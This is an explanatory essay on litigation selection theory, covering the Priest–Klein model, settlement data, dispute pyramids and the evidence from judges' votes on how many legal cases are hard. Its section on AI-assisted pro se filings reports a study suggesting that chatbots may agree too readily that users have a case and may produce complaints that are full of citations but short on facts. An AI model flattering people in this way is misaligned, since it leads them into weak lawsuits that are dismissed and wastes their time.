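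The fifty-percent bias holds for errors of any size if the distribution of disputes is symmetric and suitably shaped, such as a bell curve. It can fail when disputes bunch on one side of the standard. For example, if many drivers stay just below the speed limit, defendants will deserve to win most of the close cases, even if plaintiffs would win half of all disputes.

If the stakes are unequal, so that the plaintiff would gain αJ from a victory that costs the defendant J, the condition for trial becomes αPp − Pd > (C − S)/J. A manufacturer in a product liability case may have more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain, because other customers may rely on the judgment. A patent owner who risks losing the whole patent has more at stake than the alleged infringer. If α is greater than 1 + (C − S)/J, the case will go to trial even when both sides are certain that the plaintiff will win, because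 the defendant won't pay enough to settle. A plaintiff who badly wants public vindication can be in this position, so easy cases can reach court this way too.

The no-inferences hypothesis would follow if real litigation were close to the limit, because the win rate would be near 50% wherever the standard lay. Priest and Klein thought it was close, because only about 1% of US cases reached trial and they inferred that the parties settled the rest. But judges dispose of many cases on written motions without a trial, and Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at around two thirds. They had argued earlier, in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014), that selection is only partial, so a change in the win rate can reveal a change in the law. The win rate does change. Lahav and Siegelman found that plaintiffs won almost 70% of the cases that US federal courts decided in one quarter of 1985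 and about 30% in 2017. Siegelman and Waldfogel complain in *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes* (1999) that most tests of the model had looked for a 50% win rate, which the model predicts only in the limit.

In the model, every dispute has a right answer, and in about half of the close ones that answer favours the plaintiff. A win rate near 50% therefore does not mean that trials are toss-ups with no right answer. A lopsided win rate is also poor evidence that the cases were clear. Klerman and colleagues point out that the cases may all have been close, with the law or evidence slightly favouring the same side in most of them.

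### When one side knows more than the other

Economists now mostly use models in which one party has private information. Typically the defendant knows how strong the case is, while the plaintiff knows only how strong such cases tend to be. The disputes that go to trial in these models can be very different from those in the Priest–Klein model.

Suppose patients sue surgeons for $100,000 and a trial costs each side $10,000. Half the surgeons have weak defences and an 80% chance of losing in court, and the other half have strong defences and a 20% chance. Each surgeon knows which group he is in, but his patient doesn't, and she can make only one demand. A surgeon with a weak defence will pay up to $90,000 to avoid a trial, and one with a strong defence up to $30,000. If the patient demands $30,000, every surgeon pays. If she demands $90,000, half pay and half go to trial, where she nets $10,000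 on average, so the higher demand brings her an average of $50,000. She therefore demands $90,000, and only the surgeons with strong defences go to trial.

Patients would have won half of these disputes if all of them had gone to trial, but because of selection they win only 20% of actual trials. Keith Hylton showed in 1993 that the better-informed side generally wins more often in models of this kind. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, proved that in a simple model plaintiffs can win any share of trials, whatever share of the settled disputes they would have won at trial. Gelbach (2016) extended this result to Priest and Klein's condition for when disputes go to trial, provided the assumptions about the parties' beliefs are loosened. Gelbach also thought Klerman and Lee were too optimistic about drawing inferences from win rates.

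*Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (Waldfogel 1998) draws an even sharper contrast. As trials become rarer, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% if trials result from random differences in optimism, but either zero or 100% if they result from private information, because informed parties go to trial only when they expect to win.

A later model, from *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (Hylton 2000), includes the defendant's earlier decision whether to take care. The defendant knows whether he was careful and the plaintiff doesn't. Careless defendants settle more often than careful ones, so careful defendants are over-represented at trial. If every potential defendant takes care, or if none does, there are no trials, because the plaintiff knows what kind of defendant she is facing. Trials occur when some take care and others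 don't. The legal standard is the same throughout, so the trial rate can rise from zero without the law becoming less clear.

The assumption that one side knows everything relevant and the other knows almost nothing is extreme. When an employee sues over a discriminatory dismissal, she knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer knows more about how her work compared with that of her colleagues. Klerman and colleagues modelled disputes of this kind and found that, in most of the outcomes they studied, close cases were again the most likely to go to trial. The 50% win rate was less robust. If one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will settle nearly all the cases it would probably lose and win most of the trials that remain.

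The prediction about close cases is therefore more secure than the one about win rates. But if private information is the main cause of trials, as in the one-sided models, many cases that reach court may be ones in which the law is clear and only one party knows what happened. We therefore can't assume that litigation selects for unclear law.

### What the model takes for granted about the law

The easy-case reply holds that courts see an unusually large share of indeterminate questions, but in the Priest–Klein model no question is indeterminate. The decision standard is a single point that both parties know, and every dispute falls on one side of it, so the true probability that the plaintiff will win is always 0 or 1. The parties are uncertain only because they can't tell exactly where their dispute falls. The model therefore assumes that law is determinate and can't be evidence that it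 is.

The model's close cases are also different from hard cases. If the speed limit is 30 miles per hour, a driver who may have been doing 29 or 31 is in a close case, but every competent lawyer would agree on how the law applies at each speed. A court could hear only disputes like this one for a year without encountering an unclear rule.

Lee and Klerman interpret the errors more broadly, to include "errors in interpreting the law" as well as errors about the facts. This makes the model more realistic, since lawyers do misread statutes. But a party can misread the law only if there is a correct reading, so the broader interpretation allows for difficult law but not indeterminate law. Robert Rhee similarly criticizes the standard economic approach for implying that the decision standard has an objective probability before the court rules and that the parties can find it. To represent indeterminate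 law, a model would have to make the parties uncertain about y\* itself. Such uncertainty is especially likely when the conduct is new.

The model's σ can be high because the law is unclear or because the evidence is poor. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, estimated the model separately for contract, property and tort cases. (A tort is a civil wrong such as negligence.) Uncertainty about outcomes was highest in tort, which he took as support for critics who say that people don't clearly understand tort standards. They may be right, but tort cases often depend on what witnesses saw in a few seconds, while contract cases usually involve documents, so weaker evidence could also explain the higher σ in tort.

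The model was also built for trials, whereas scholars who think law is indeterminate rely mostly on published appeals. By the time of an appeal, the trial court has usually settled the facts, so an unclear rule is a more plausible reason for the parties to keep litigating. They have also read each other's arguments, so they have less private information that could explain why they disagree. It is reasonable to expect appeals to involve more unclear law than trials do, but this doesn't follow from the Priest–Klein model itself.

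### Open questions that both sides settle

The condition for trial depends on the difference between the two sides' probabilities, whatever their level. Suppose a $90,000 claim depends on a statute that no court has interpreted, and lawyers on both sides think the chances are even. With the same costs as before, the plaintiff will take anything above $30,000 and the defendant will pay anything up to $60,000, so they can settle at around $45,000. If both sides were certain that the plaintiff would win, they could settle at anything from $75,000 to $105,000. The claim stays out of court whether the legal question is open or clear, though the settlement amount differs.

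Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *The Judging Game*, derive this formally. If the parties hold the same beliefs, they settle, however evenly balanced the arguments are. In their basic model, hard cases reach court only when one side thinks it knows that the judge leans its way and the other side doesn't share that belief. If both sides expect the judge to be neutral, a hard case settles just as an easy one does.

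This weakens the easy-case argument, because the disputes that never reach court also include those in which both lawyers told their clients that nobody could predict the outcome. Good legal advice may even increase the number of such disputes, since two experienced lawyers are more likely than two angry clients to agree that a case could go either way.

Game theorists have made a similar point in criticizing the Priest–Klein model, which doesn't let the parties talk to each other. Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot rationally go on disagreeing. If litigants could honestly share what they knew, they would agree about their chances and settle every dispute, however close. Real litigants have reasons to bluff, so Lee and Klerman doubt that they would share everything. Still, the theorem shows that a dispute goes to trial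 because the parties have failed to reach a common view of it, and they can reach one even when the legal question is wide open.

The settlement amount does carry some information. A claim that would be worth $90,000 if it were certain to succeed, and that settles for $45,000, probably involved real doubt. But the doubt might have been about a witness or the size of the loss rather than the law. Settlement terms are also often confidential.

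### Why the hidden share can't be read off from the courts

Suppose hard questions reach court more often than easy ones, and half of all reported cases are hard. The share of hard questions in law as a whole could still be almost anything, as two hypothetical populations show.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hard questions | 10,000 (1%) | 100,000 (10%) |
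| Hard questions that people litigate | 500 (5% of them) | 500 (0.5% of them) |
| Easy questions | 990,000 | 900,000 |
| Easy questions that people litigate | 495 (0.05% of them) | 495 (0.055% of them) |
| Hard share of litigated questions | 50.3% | 50.3% |

Hard questions are ten times as common in B as in A, but the courts in both populations hear the same number of cases, and the same proportion of those cases are hard. In both populations, hard questions are more likely to be litigated than easy ones, as claimed in the easy-case reply.

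The general relationship is easiest to write in odds. Let h be the hard share of all legal questions and q the hard share of litigated ones. Let rh be the rate at which people litigate hard questions and re the rate for easy ones. Then

q/(1 − q) = h/(1 − h) × rh/re

The odds that a legal question is hard in the whole population equal the odds in court divided by the ratio rh/re. The ratio is 100 in population A, which gives odds of about 1 to 99. In B it is about 9, which gives odds of 1 to 9. If the ratio were 1, court cases would be a fair sample and half of all legal questions would be hard. The ratio could be below 1 in some areas. A tenant who can't tell whether she has a claim may be less likely to sue than one who knows she has one, and then hard questions would be more common outside the courts than inside them.

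For example, nine in ten appeals might depend on an open question. Open questions would then make up 1% of all legal questions if they reached appeal 891 times as often as settled ones, and 50% if they reached appeal nine times as often, and neither ratio is absurd.

The ratio covers every stage between an act and a decided case, so it is the product of the ratios at each exit. There are six exits between everyday acts and the highest court. If hard questions are twice as likely as easy ones to get past each exit, they are 64 times as likely to get past all six. If they are only 1.2 times as likely to get past each one, the overall ratio is about 3. Modest disagreements about how people complain, sue and appeal therefore lead to large ones about how much law is unclear. The Priest–Klein model describes one of these exits, the choice between settlement and trial, and even there the result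 depends on σ and the cost of a trial.

Katz and Sandroni give a formal example in which the mix of cases outside court can't be inferred from the mix in court. They add a judge who has to decide whether to put effort into studying the arguments. If judges always studied them, the parties could foresee the result of every easy case and would settle it. Only evenly balanced cases would be left, and studying those wouldn't help. If judges never studied the arguments, easy cases would become unpredictable and reach court as often as hard ones, and judges would make avoidable mistakes.

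The system settles down between these extremes, when there are just enough easy cases in court to make studying the arguments barely worthwhile. An unbiased judge who doesn't study gets half of the easy cases wrong, so the balance comes when

½ × (easy share in court) × (cost to the judge of an avoidable error) = cost to the judge of studying a case

If the judge minds making an error ten times as much as studying, a fifth of the cases in court will be easy. The share of easy cases among all disputes doesn't appear in the equation, so the fraction is the same whether 50% or 99% of disputes are easy. When a larger share of disputes is easy, fewer reach court, but the mix of those that do stays the same.

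Few judges can be this calculating, and the exact result depends on both judges and litigants being so. The odds formula does not depend on these assumptions and applies to any filter. Given the formula, a defender of easy cases must either measure the ratio of litigation rates, which requires records of disputes that courts never decided, or estimate the hidden share in some other way.

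## Comparing disputes that settle, reach judgment or are never brought

Most settled disputes leave no public record, so few researchers have been able to compare them with the disputes that courts decide. Those who did used insurers' files, medieval court rolls and forms that New York lawyers must file. Most of them found litigation selection, but it often differed from the selection in the Priest–Klein model, where close disputes are the most likely to reach trial.

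### Malpractice claims that physicians re-examined

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers. A physician in the relevant specialty read each file along with the medical records and scored the evidence that a medical error had caused the injury, from 1 (little or none) to 6 (virtually certain). The researchers counted a score of 4 or more as an error. By that test, 37% of the claims involved no error.

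Of the claims without an error, 23% went to trial, compared with 10% of the claims with one. Patients won 9% of the trials over claims without an error and 43% of the trials over claims with one. Out of court, 34% of the claims without an error and 77% of the claims with one ended in a payment. Weak claims were therefore overrepresented at trial.

The same figures show that some cases reach trial even though they are not close. Of all the claims without an error, the reviewers marked only 85 as close calls, but 117 went to a verdict. So at least 32 claims went to trial even though the reviewer saw at most modest evidence of an error.

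Private information could produce this pattern, and so could unequal stakes, if doctors protect their reputations by settling any claim they might lose. Studdert and colleagues emphasize how hard it is, before a claim is under way, for patients and their lawyers to find out what happened.

One weakness of the study is that the reviewers knew how each claim had ended, although they were told to ignore it. When a second physician re-read a tenth of the files, the two agreed only moderately about whether there had been an error. *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007) analysed the same claims and found that a trial verdict was the strongest predictor of a good claim going unpaid. Either juries often got these cases wrong, or insurers chose to fight claims with flaws that the reviewers missed. The reviewers were also answering a medical question, so whether a claim looked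 clear or close to them depended on what the records showed about the treatment, not on how clear the law was.

### Verdicts in cases that had already settled

In thirteenth-century England, victims of crime and their relatives could prosecute the offender themselves and take money to drop the case. After 1239 the royal judges usually sent defendants to trial even if the parties had settled. They could do this without the prosecutor's help because jurors were local men who reported what they already knew. In *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, Klerman used the surviving court rolls to compare verdicts in settled and unsettled prosecutions from 1239 to 1263.

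One such case began when a man named John caught Ivo Quarel fishing without permission. Ivo hit John on the head with a hatchet, carried him off to another county, draped him in linen and told the neighbours he was a thief. John later settled, but the jurors still told the judges what Ivo had done, and Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

| How the prosecution ended | Cases with a verdict | Guilty as charged | Guilty in part | Innocent |
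|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parties settled | 60 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| The prosecutor pursued it to trial | 123 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| The prosecutor dropped it | 57 | 21% | 5% | 74% |

Guilty defendants were therefore much more common among settlements than among contested trials. (In their retrospective, Klerman and Lee attach the 82% and the 37% to the wrong groups, so readers may come across this result in reverse.)

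Klerman's main explanation is unequal stakes. Fines went to the king, so a conviction usually cost the defendant far more than it brought the prosecutor, and a defendant who expected to lose had a strong reason to pay the prosecutor to drop the case. The same pattern would also arise if defendants knew more than prosecutors. Evidence on stakes from modern courts is weaker. Klerman and Lee cite a study by Daniel Kessler and colleagues in which plaintiffs won only slightly less often when defendants had more to lose, and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

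The partial verdicts fit the close-case idea better. They were nearly four times as common in contested trials as in settlements, which we would expect if the parties found it hardest to agree when a defendant had done something wrong but less than the prosecutor alleged.

Missing records could undermine these results. No verdict survives for 68 of the 128 cases known to have settled, and if all of those defendants were innocent, the settled cases would look much like the contested ones. Klerman thinks this is unlikely, because clerks carefully recorded innocent verdicts in the dropped cases. Jurors might also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt, but he points out that this inference would make sense only if guilty people really did settle more often. As with the malpractice claims, the verdicts concern what people did, so they can't show how often the law was unclear.

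### Settlement amounts in New York

Contingent-fee lawyers take a share of what their client recovers, and get nothing if the client loses. In New York City they must report how each claim ended, even if they never filed suit. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) uses the reports from Manhattan and the Bronx for 2004 to 2013, which cover 292,689 claims. The reports are confidential, and the researchers got access through a court order.

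The average settlement was $89,168 and the average judgment was $92,534, even though plaintiffs got nothing in 71% of the judgments. If defendants knew more than plaintiffs and fought only the weak claims, settlements should have been worth more on average than judgments. Helland, Klerman and Lee suggest in a companion paper, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), that there may have been little or no selection. In their model, each side misjudges the damages by a percentage that doesn't depend on the size of the claim, so large and small claims are equally likely to go to trial. They also show that the standard models, including Priest and Klein's, can fit the same figures with extra assumptions.

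However, dollar amounts are a poor guide to how close a case was. Suppose that every claim certain to bring $90,000 settles for that sum, and every claim with an even chance of bringing $180,000 goes to trial. Courts would then try only close cases, yet the average settlement and the average judgment would both be $90,000. The New York figures are therefore evidence against selection by value, but not against selection by closeness. Selection by value also seems to vary between courts, since Klerman and Lee report that Leandra Lederman found US Tax Court cases more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake.

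### How win rates change as trials become rarer

Court records alone are enough to test one prediction of the model, that plaintiffs' win rate at trial gets closer to 50% as trials become rarer. According to Klerman and Lee, Waldfogel found this in US data. Where only about a tenth of cases were tried, plaintiffs won close to half of the trials, but win rates varied widely where trials were more common.

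Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, found the same tendency in about half a million observations from Taiwan. Taiwan is a demanding test of a model built with American courts in mind, because litigants there are much less likely to have a lawyer and have no broad right to see each other's evidence before trial. Chang and Hubbard also found no sign of win rates moving towards zero or 100%, as they would if private information were the main cause of trials. They conclude, very tentatively, that excessive optimism on both sides is the better explanation.

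These two studies are the best support for the claim that trials select close cases, but the support is indirect. Plaintiffs would also win half the time if half the claims courts heard were hopeless and half were certain to win.

In a study that Klerman and Lee describe, Peter Siegelman and John Donohue found evidence that selection is incomplete. They expected workers to bring weaker discrimination claims during recessions, when new jobs are scarce. The win rate at trial fell during recessions. It would have stayed the same if settlement had removed all the extra weak claims, so some of them must have reached trial.

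### How many suits settle

In Laurence Ross's classic study of car-insurance claims, 64% settled, 4% went to trial, and 32% ended with neither a trial nor a payment. Helland and colleagues suggest that the often-repeated figure of 95% of cases settling may come from misreading this study, by counting every claim that didn't go to trial as settled.

Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, examined about 3,300 suits in two federal districts, one in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia. They estimated that 57.7% of suits settled in one district and 71.6% in the other. Even these figures are probably too high, because they classified fewer than 1% of suits as abandoned, which Helland and colleagues consider unrealistic, and so must have counted some abandoned suits as settlements. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a settlement. Alexander,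 Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, proposed a definition based on whether the parties resolved the dispute themselves, and used machine learning to count such cases in federal court records.

The popular belief is closer to the truth for the New York claims, of which 84% settled, 13% were abandoned and just over 1% reached a judgment. It is often badly wrong outside the United States, where settlement rates are often 20% or lower, according to Klerman and Lee, who cite a survey of the largest economies by Yun-chien Chang and Klerman. In Taiwan the rate is below 25%.

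The fewer suits settle, the less the share of hard cases among decided suits can differ from the share among all filed suits. Suppose that half of the suits courts decide are hard. If courts decide one suit in three and the rest settle, the hard share of all filed suits could range from 17%, if every settled suit was easy, to 83%, if every settled suit was hard. If courts decide four suits in five, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. A researcher estimating the hard share of filed suits would therefore do better to sample a country where few suits settle, although the sample would still leave out disputes that nobody took to court.

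Many of the suits that don't settle are not close either. Eisenberg reports the outcomes of 1,672 employment discrimination suits in US federal courts between 1988 and 2003. Courts dismissed 19% and ruled against the worker on summary judgment in another 18%, which means the judge saw no factual dispute that needed a trial. The parties settled 58%, and 6% went to trial.

Debt collection in US state courts provides many more examples, as Paula Hannaford-Agor and Daniel Wilf-Townsend have documented. Lenders and debt buyers file suits in bulk against people who mostly have no lawyer. Many defendants never respond, and the court then gives a default judgment, a ruling for the claimant because nobody contested the claim. Some of these defendants had a good defence, for example that the debt was too old to enforce or belonged to someone else, so a default doesn't prove the claimant was right.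 But whether a borrower must repay a loan is among the easiest legal questions, so trial courts evidently deal with easy questions routinely.

### Grievances that never become claims

In 1981, William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat published the standard account of how disputes begin. Someone has to recognize an experience as an injury (naming), hold another person responsible for it (blaming) and ask that person for a remedy (claiming). People can drop out at any step. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation, for instance, long accepted breathlessness as part of the job, so it didn't occur to them that anyone had wronged them.

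Richard Miller and Sarat used a US household survey to estimate how many grievances become claims and lawsuits, and the result became known as the dispute pyramid. For every 1,000 grievances involving at least $1,000, people made 718 claims. The other side resisted 449 of these, people took 103 to a lawyer, and 50 became lawsuits. For discrimination, 1,000 grievances led to only 294 claims and 8 lawsuits.

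The 269 claims that the other side accepted without a dispute are good candidates for easy cases, although some of those people may have given way out of goodwill or because it was cheap. It is harder to interpret the 282 grievances that people never raised. Some people must have realized that the law was against them. That kind of silence supports the easy-case reply, but there are several others:

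- **Cost.** In the Legal Services Corporation's 2022 survey of low-income Americans, people got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of the civil legal problems that had substantially affected them. Nearly half of those who hadn't sought help gave cost as a reason.
- **Ignorance.** Studdert and colleagues note that the great majority of patients whom negligent treatment injures never sue. Many probably don't know that anyone was negligent.
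- **Low stakes.** Few people will spend a day in court over $50, which was D'Amato's point about cases that nobody troubles to contest.
- **Fear.** A tenant may have an obvious right to working heating and still say nothing, because the landlord might not renew the lease.

None of these reasons shows that the law was unclear. The tenant's case is easy, and so are many claims for $50. But unclear law can also keep people from suing, because a lawyer who is paid only if the client wins has good reason to turn away a case that depends on an untested argument.

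Poverty doesn't always keep people from claiming. In New York, where contingent fees let clients hire a lawyer without paying in advance, Helland and colleagues found the most claims per person in poorer areas such as Harlem and the Bronx. They suggest that poorer people may suffer more injuries, or that a few thousand dollars matters more to them. Even with a lawyer, clients abandoned 22% of the claims that ended before a suit was filed, compared with 6% of those that reached court.

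Researchers could estimate how many unspoken grievances raise hard legal questions by asking several lawyers how the law applies to each grievance in a random sample, much as Studdert and colleagues asked physicians about treatment. In legal needs surveys, people report what happened to them and what they did about it, which doesn't reveal whether the law gave a clear answer.

### What happens when filing gets cheaper

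If cost keeps many disputes out of court, cheaper filing should change which disputes reach court. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for such a change after generative AI made it easier to write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. A pro se litigant is one without a lawyer.

The study covers about 2.8 million US federal civil suits from the fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 11.33% of the suits before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. Their share had barely changed for years, but after the release it rose by about three percentage points a year and reached 22.3% in the final quarter. The average number of suits they filed per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number filed by lawyers fell by 3%. The self-represented share rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases, but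 it hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell in immigration cases.

Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI use by scoring 12,842 complaints from self-represented litigants on three features common in AI-written prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI systems overuse, and a varied vocabulary. The share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release among complaints written freely rather than on a court form.

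The high-scoring complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in other recent complaints, but they did worse in court. Among the suits that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring group and 53.6% of the rest. Some 48% ended before the defendant had formally answered, compared with 39% of the others. About 79% of plaintiffs in the high-scoring group had not appeared earlier in the sample, against 70% of other plaintiffs, so a few habitual litigants can't account for the pattern.

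Cohen-Sasson offers two main explanations. The first is that AI may lead people to file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped, either by making the writing easy or by agreeing too readily that they have a case. The second is that AI may produce complaints that are full of legal citations but don't set out the facts a court needs. Only the first would change the mix of disputes, and the study can't separate the two.

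It also can't prove that AI caused the rise in filings. The scoring method flags some complaints filed before ChatGPT was released, and many of the recent suits are still pending. A dismissal doesn't always mean the legal question was easy, since courts also dismiss suits that plaintiffs stop pursuing.

The large rise in self-represented filings suggests that the litigation rate for hard questions relative to easy ones can change within a few years. If most of the additional suits are clear losers, easy cases now make up a larger share of federal suits than they did in 2022, even where the law has not changed.

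## What judges' votes and ratings show

Appeals leave much better records than settled disputes. In the US federal courts of appeals, three judges normally vote on each case, and each judge votes on thousands of cases over a career. Researchers can therefore estimate how often judges reach different results on the same case or the same kind of case. Disagreement doesn't always mean the law is indeterminate, though, because a judge can also disagree with a colleague by mistake.

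### What judges say about their own cases

Judges who say that hard cases are rare tend to put them at about 10% of the total. In 1924 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, wrote that "nine-tenths, perhaps more" of the cases before a court are predetermined. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge in Washington, estimated in 1983 that he had to exercise discretion in 5 to 15% of appeals, and his colleague Patricia Wald put the figure at 15% in 1992. *Measuring Judicial Discretion* (Huang 2007) collects these estimates.

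These estimates are impressions, and judges have some reason to keep them low. Joshua Fischman, who tries to test such claims against votes in *How Many Cases Are Easy?* (2021), observes that judges are often reluctant to admit that they make law. A judge's answer also depends on their theory of law. A judge who agrees with Dworkin that hard questions have right answers could agonize over a case for a month and still report no discretion, while a follower of Hart might report discretion in the same case.

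The figure is much lower than litigation selection seems to imply, since selection should leave mostly hard cases for trial and appeal. One reason may be that some easy appeals have little chance of settling. A person facing deportation has good reason to appeal even with a poor chance of winning, and the two sides can't compromise on a sum of money.

The two views are also easier to reconcile because hard cases can be rare among all appeals but common among the ones people read. When Huang wrote, the federal appeals courts disposed of more than 60,000 appeals a year. They dismissed about half before a panel considered the merits, and they published only about 5,000 opinions. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, explained in 1983 that courts save full opinions for decisions that develop or clarify the law. If 10% of the roughly 30,000 decisions on the merits were hard, and judges published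 an opinion in each, hard cases would account for 3,000 of the 5,000 published opinions, or 60%. With Wald's figure of 15%, the share would be 90%.

### Why dissents and party voting are poor measures

Dissent counts are an imperfect check on the judges' estimates because judges who disagree with their colleagues don't always say so. Writing a dissent takes time, rarely changes the result, and can annoy people the judge will work with for decades. After a surge of immigration appeals in the early 2000s, the dissent rate in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fell slightly, according to an article that the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog discusses in *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*. The law is unlikely to have become clearer at the same time, so the drop probably reflects the judges' heavier workload.

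Unanimity would be weak evidence that a case was easy even if every judge voted sincerely. If a question divides a large court evenly, a panel of three judges chosen at random will still be unanimous 25% of the time. If it divides the court 90 to 10, the panel will be unanimous 73% of the time. Judges who share a political outlook may also agree on a question that the law leaves open, a possibility Singer and Hasnas emphasize. A dissent doesn't prove that a case was hard either, because the dissenter may have misread a clear statute.

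Another common measure compares the votes of judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents. Suppose Democratic appointees vote for the union in 60% of labor cases and Republican appointees do so in 50%. This ten-point gap would appear if 10% of the cases were hard and every judge followed party lines in those, or if every case were hard and party only slightly influenced judges' votes. If Democratic appointees are friendlier to unions in disputes over organizing and Republican appointees are friendlier to them in disputes over free speech, the differences could cancel out, leaving no overall gap on a deeply divided court. The measure also leaves out disagreements between appointees of the same party.

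### Fischman's bound

Fischman's method relies on only one premise about law, that reasonable judges do not disagree in easy cases. If two judges would vote differently on a case, then either the case is hard or at least one of them has made a clear error. The researcher doesn't have to read the cases and decide which are hard. The method identifies the combinations of hard cases and clear errors that could account for the votes, rather than producing a single estimate.

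The reasoning is simplest for two judges, A and B, who receive cases at random from the same docket.

1. Let a and b be the shares of cases in which each judge votes for the claimant. Because the cases are assigned at random, any lasting difference between a and b comes from the judges and not from their cases.
2. Let D be the share of the docket on which the two would vote differently if both heard every case. D must be at least as large as the gap between a and b. If A would favor 20 claimants in every 100 and B would favor 50, there are at least 30 claimants whom B would favor and A would not.
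3. Let h be the share of cases that are hard, and let e be the average share of the two judges' votes that are clear errors, meaning votes for the wrong side in an easy case. Disagreements in hard cases can make up at most h of the docket. Each disagreement in an easy case uses up at least one error, so those can make up at most 2e.
4. Putting these together,

h + 2e ≥ D ≥ |a − b|

In the example, the hard share plus twice the error rate must come to at least 30%.

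| Share of cases that are hard | Lowest average error rate that fits the votes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 30% | 0% |

If only 10% of these cases are hard, the two judges must get at least a tenth of all their cases clearly wrong. If judges almost never make clear errors, nearly a third of the cases must be hard. We can't tell from the votes which position is right, but we can rule out the view that hard cases and clear errors are both rare.

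The bound sets a minimum but no maximum. Every combination in the table remains possible if we raise either number, because judges can agree in hard cases as well as in easy ones. Two judges with identical politics might vote the same way on a docket made up entirely of open questions, and the formula would then allow a hard share anywhere from zero to 100%.

The gap in voting rates can also greatly understate disagreement. A and B disagree in exactly 30 cases out of 100 only if B favors everyone A favors and 30 others. If they favor entirely different people, they disagree in 70. Statisticians call the first pattern monotonicity, meaning that the more lenient judge is at least as lenient in every case. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) reports on research that tested for this pattern in five legal settings, including the US Supreme Court and the Norwegian Court of Appeals. Individual judges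 departed from it, although those who voted for the tougher result in a case were still stricter on average than those who didn't. The researchers found that these exceptions do little harm to studies that use random assignment to estimate, for example, the effects of imprisonment. For Fischman's purpose, the exceptions mean that the gap in voting rates is still a valid minimum, but judges disagree more often than that, possibly much more often.

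Chance can instead inflate the estimate of disagreement. Two judges who would each favor 35% of claimants in the long run will differ by ten percentage points or more about a third of the time if each hears only 50 cases. A researcher who picks the harshest and the most lenient judge from a large court is especially likely to mistake luck for disagreement. On panels, a judge who goes along with two colleagues hides a disagreement that would have appeared if each had decided alone.

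### Asylum appeals and the D.C. Circuit

Fischman applied the method to two sets of appeals and got very different results. In Ninth Circuit asylum appeals, judges disagreed so widely that many of the cases must be hard, many of the decisions must be clear errors, or both.

That is a serious problem for the 10% figure, at least in this field. It's also surprising if easy cases tend to settle. Asylum seekers have so much at stake that many with hopeless cases will appeal, which should fill the docket with easy cases on which judges agree. But some of the disagreement may have little to do with unclear law. Asylum claims often depend on whether an applicant's account of persecution is believable, and two judges can agree on every legal rule and still differ about that. Fischman counts a case as "hard" if reasonable judges could disagree about it for any reason.

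The votes in labor and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, were consistent with the claim that 90% of cases are easy and 1% of decisions are clear errors. Under the two-judge formula, those figures allow a gap of up to 12 points, 10 from hard cases and 2 from errors. Edwards and Wald both sat on this court, so the votes fit what they said about their own work. These cases are also a fairly demanding test, because unions and pollution rules divide the political parties.

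The votes are consistent with the 90% claim, but this is a weak result. They set no upper limit on the share of cases that aren't easy, so they are also consistent with a claim that only 60% are easy. A defender of easy cases can still point out that the D.C. Circuit votes could have contradicted the judges' estimates and didn't. In the asylum appeals, the votes do contradict such estimates. A single figure is therefore unlikely to hold for appeals in general, let alone for law in general.

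### When a case feels difficult

Cardozo, Edwards and Wald relied on judges' impressions of how difficult cases were, which votes don't record. US law often depends on such impressions, as when judges decide whether an official violated a "clearly established" right or whether a statute's wording is clear. In *Judicial Perceptions of Legal Difficulty*, Sheppard, Coenen and Moshirnia (2026) tested how reliable these impressions are by asking laypeople in one study and judges in another to decide cases and rate their difficulty.

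In both groups, the difficulty ratings were closely related to how the votes divided. On average, judges found a case easier when they were in a larger majority and harder when they were in a smaller minority. So when a judge finds a case unusually difficult, the question may not be evenly balanced, and most other judges might decisively reject that judge's view.

A simple model of judging produces the same pattern. Suppose judges' impressions of the strength of a case vary around its true strength in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and each judge votes for whichever side seems stronger. If the two sides are exactly equal, the judges split evenly, and each sees one side as stronger, by 0.8 units on average. If the plaintiff's case is actually stronger by two units, about 98% of judges vote for the plaintiff, and on average they see that side as stronger by about two units.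 The other 2% see the defendant's case as stronger. Few of them misjudge the case by much more than the two units needed to change their vote, so on average they see the defendant as ahead by less than 0.4 units. The few judges who get this lopsided case wrong therefore find it closer, on average, than judges find an evenly balanced one.

The finding suggests that the judges' estimates may be too high or too low. Edwards felt he had discretion in 5 to 15% of appeals, but nearly all of his colleagues may have found some of those easy. He may also have felt sure about other appeals that would have divided them. If three judges each say that 10% of their cases are hard, the share that at least one finds hard could range from 10%, if they all have the same cases in mind, to 30%, if they have none in common.

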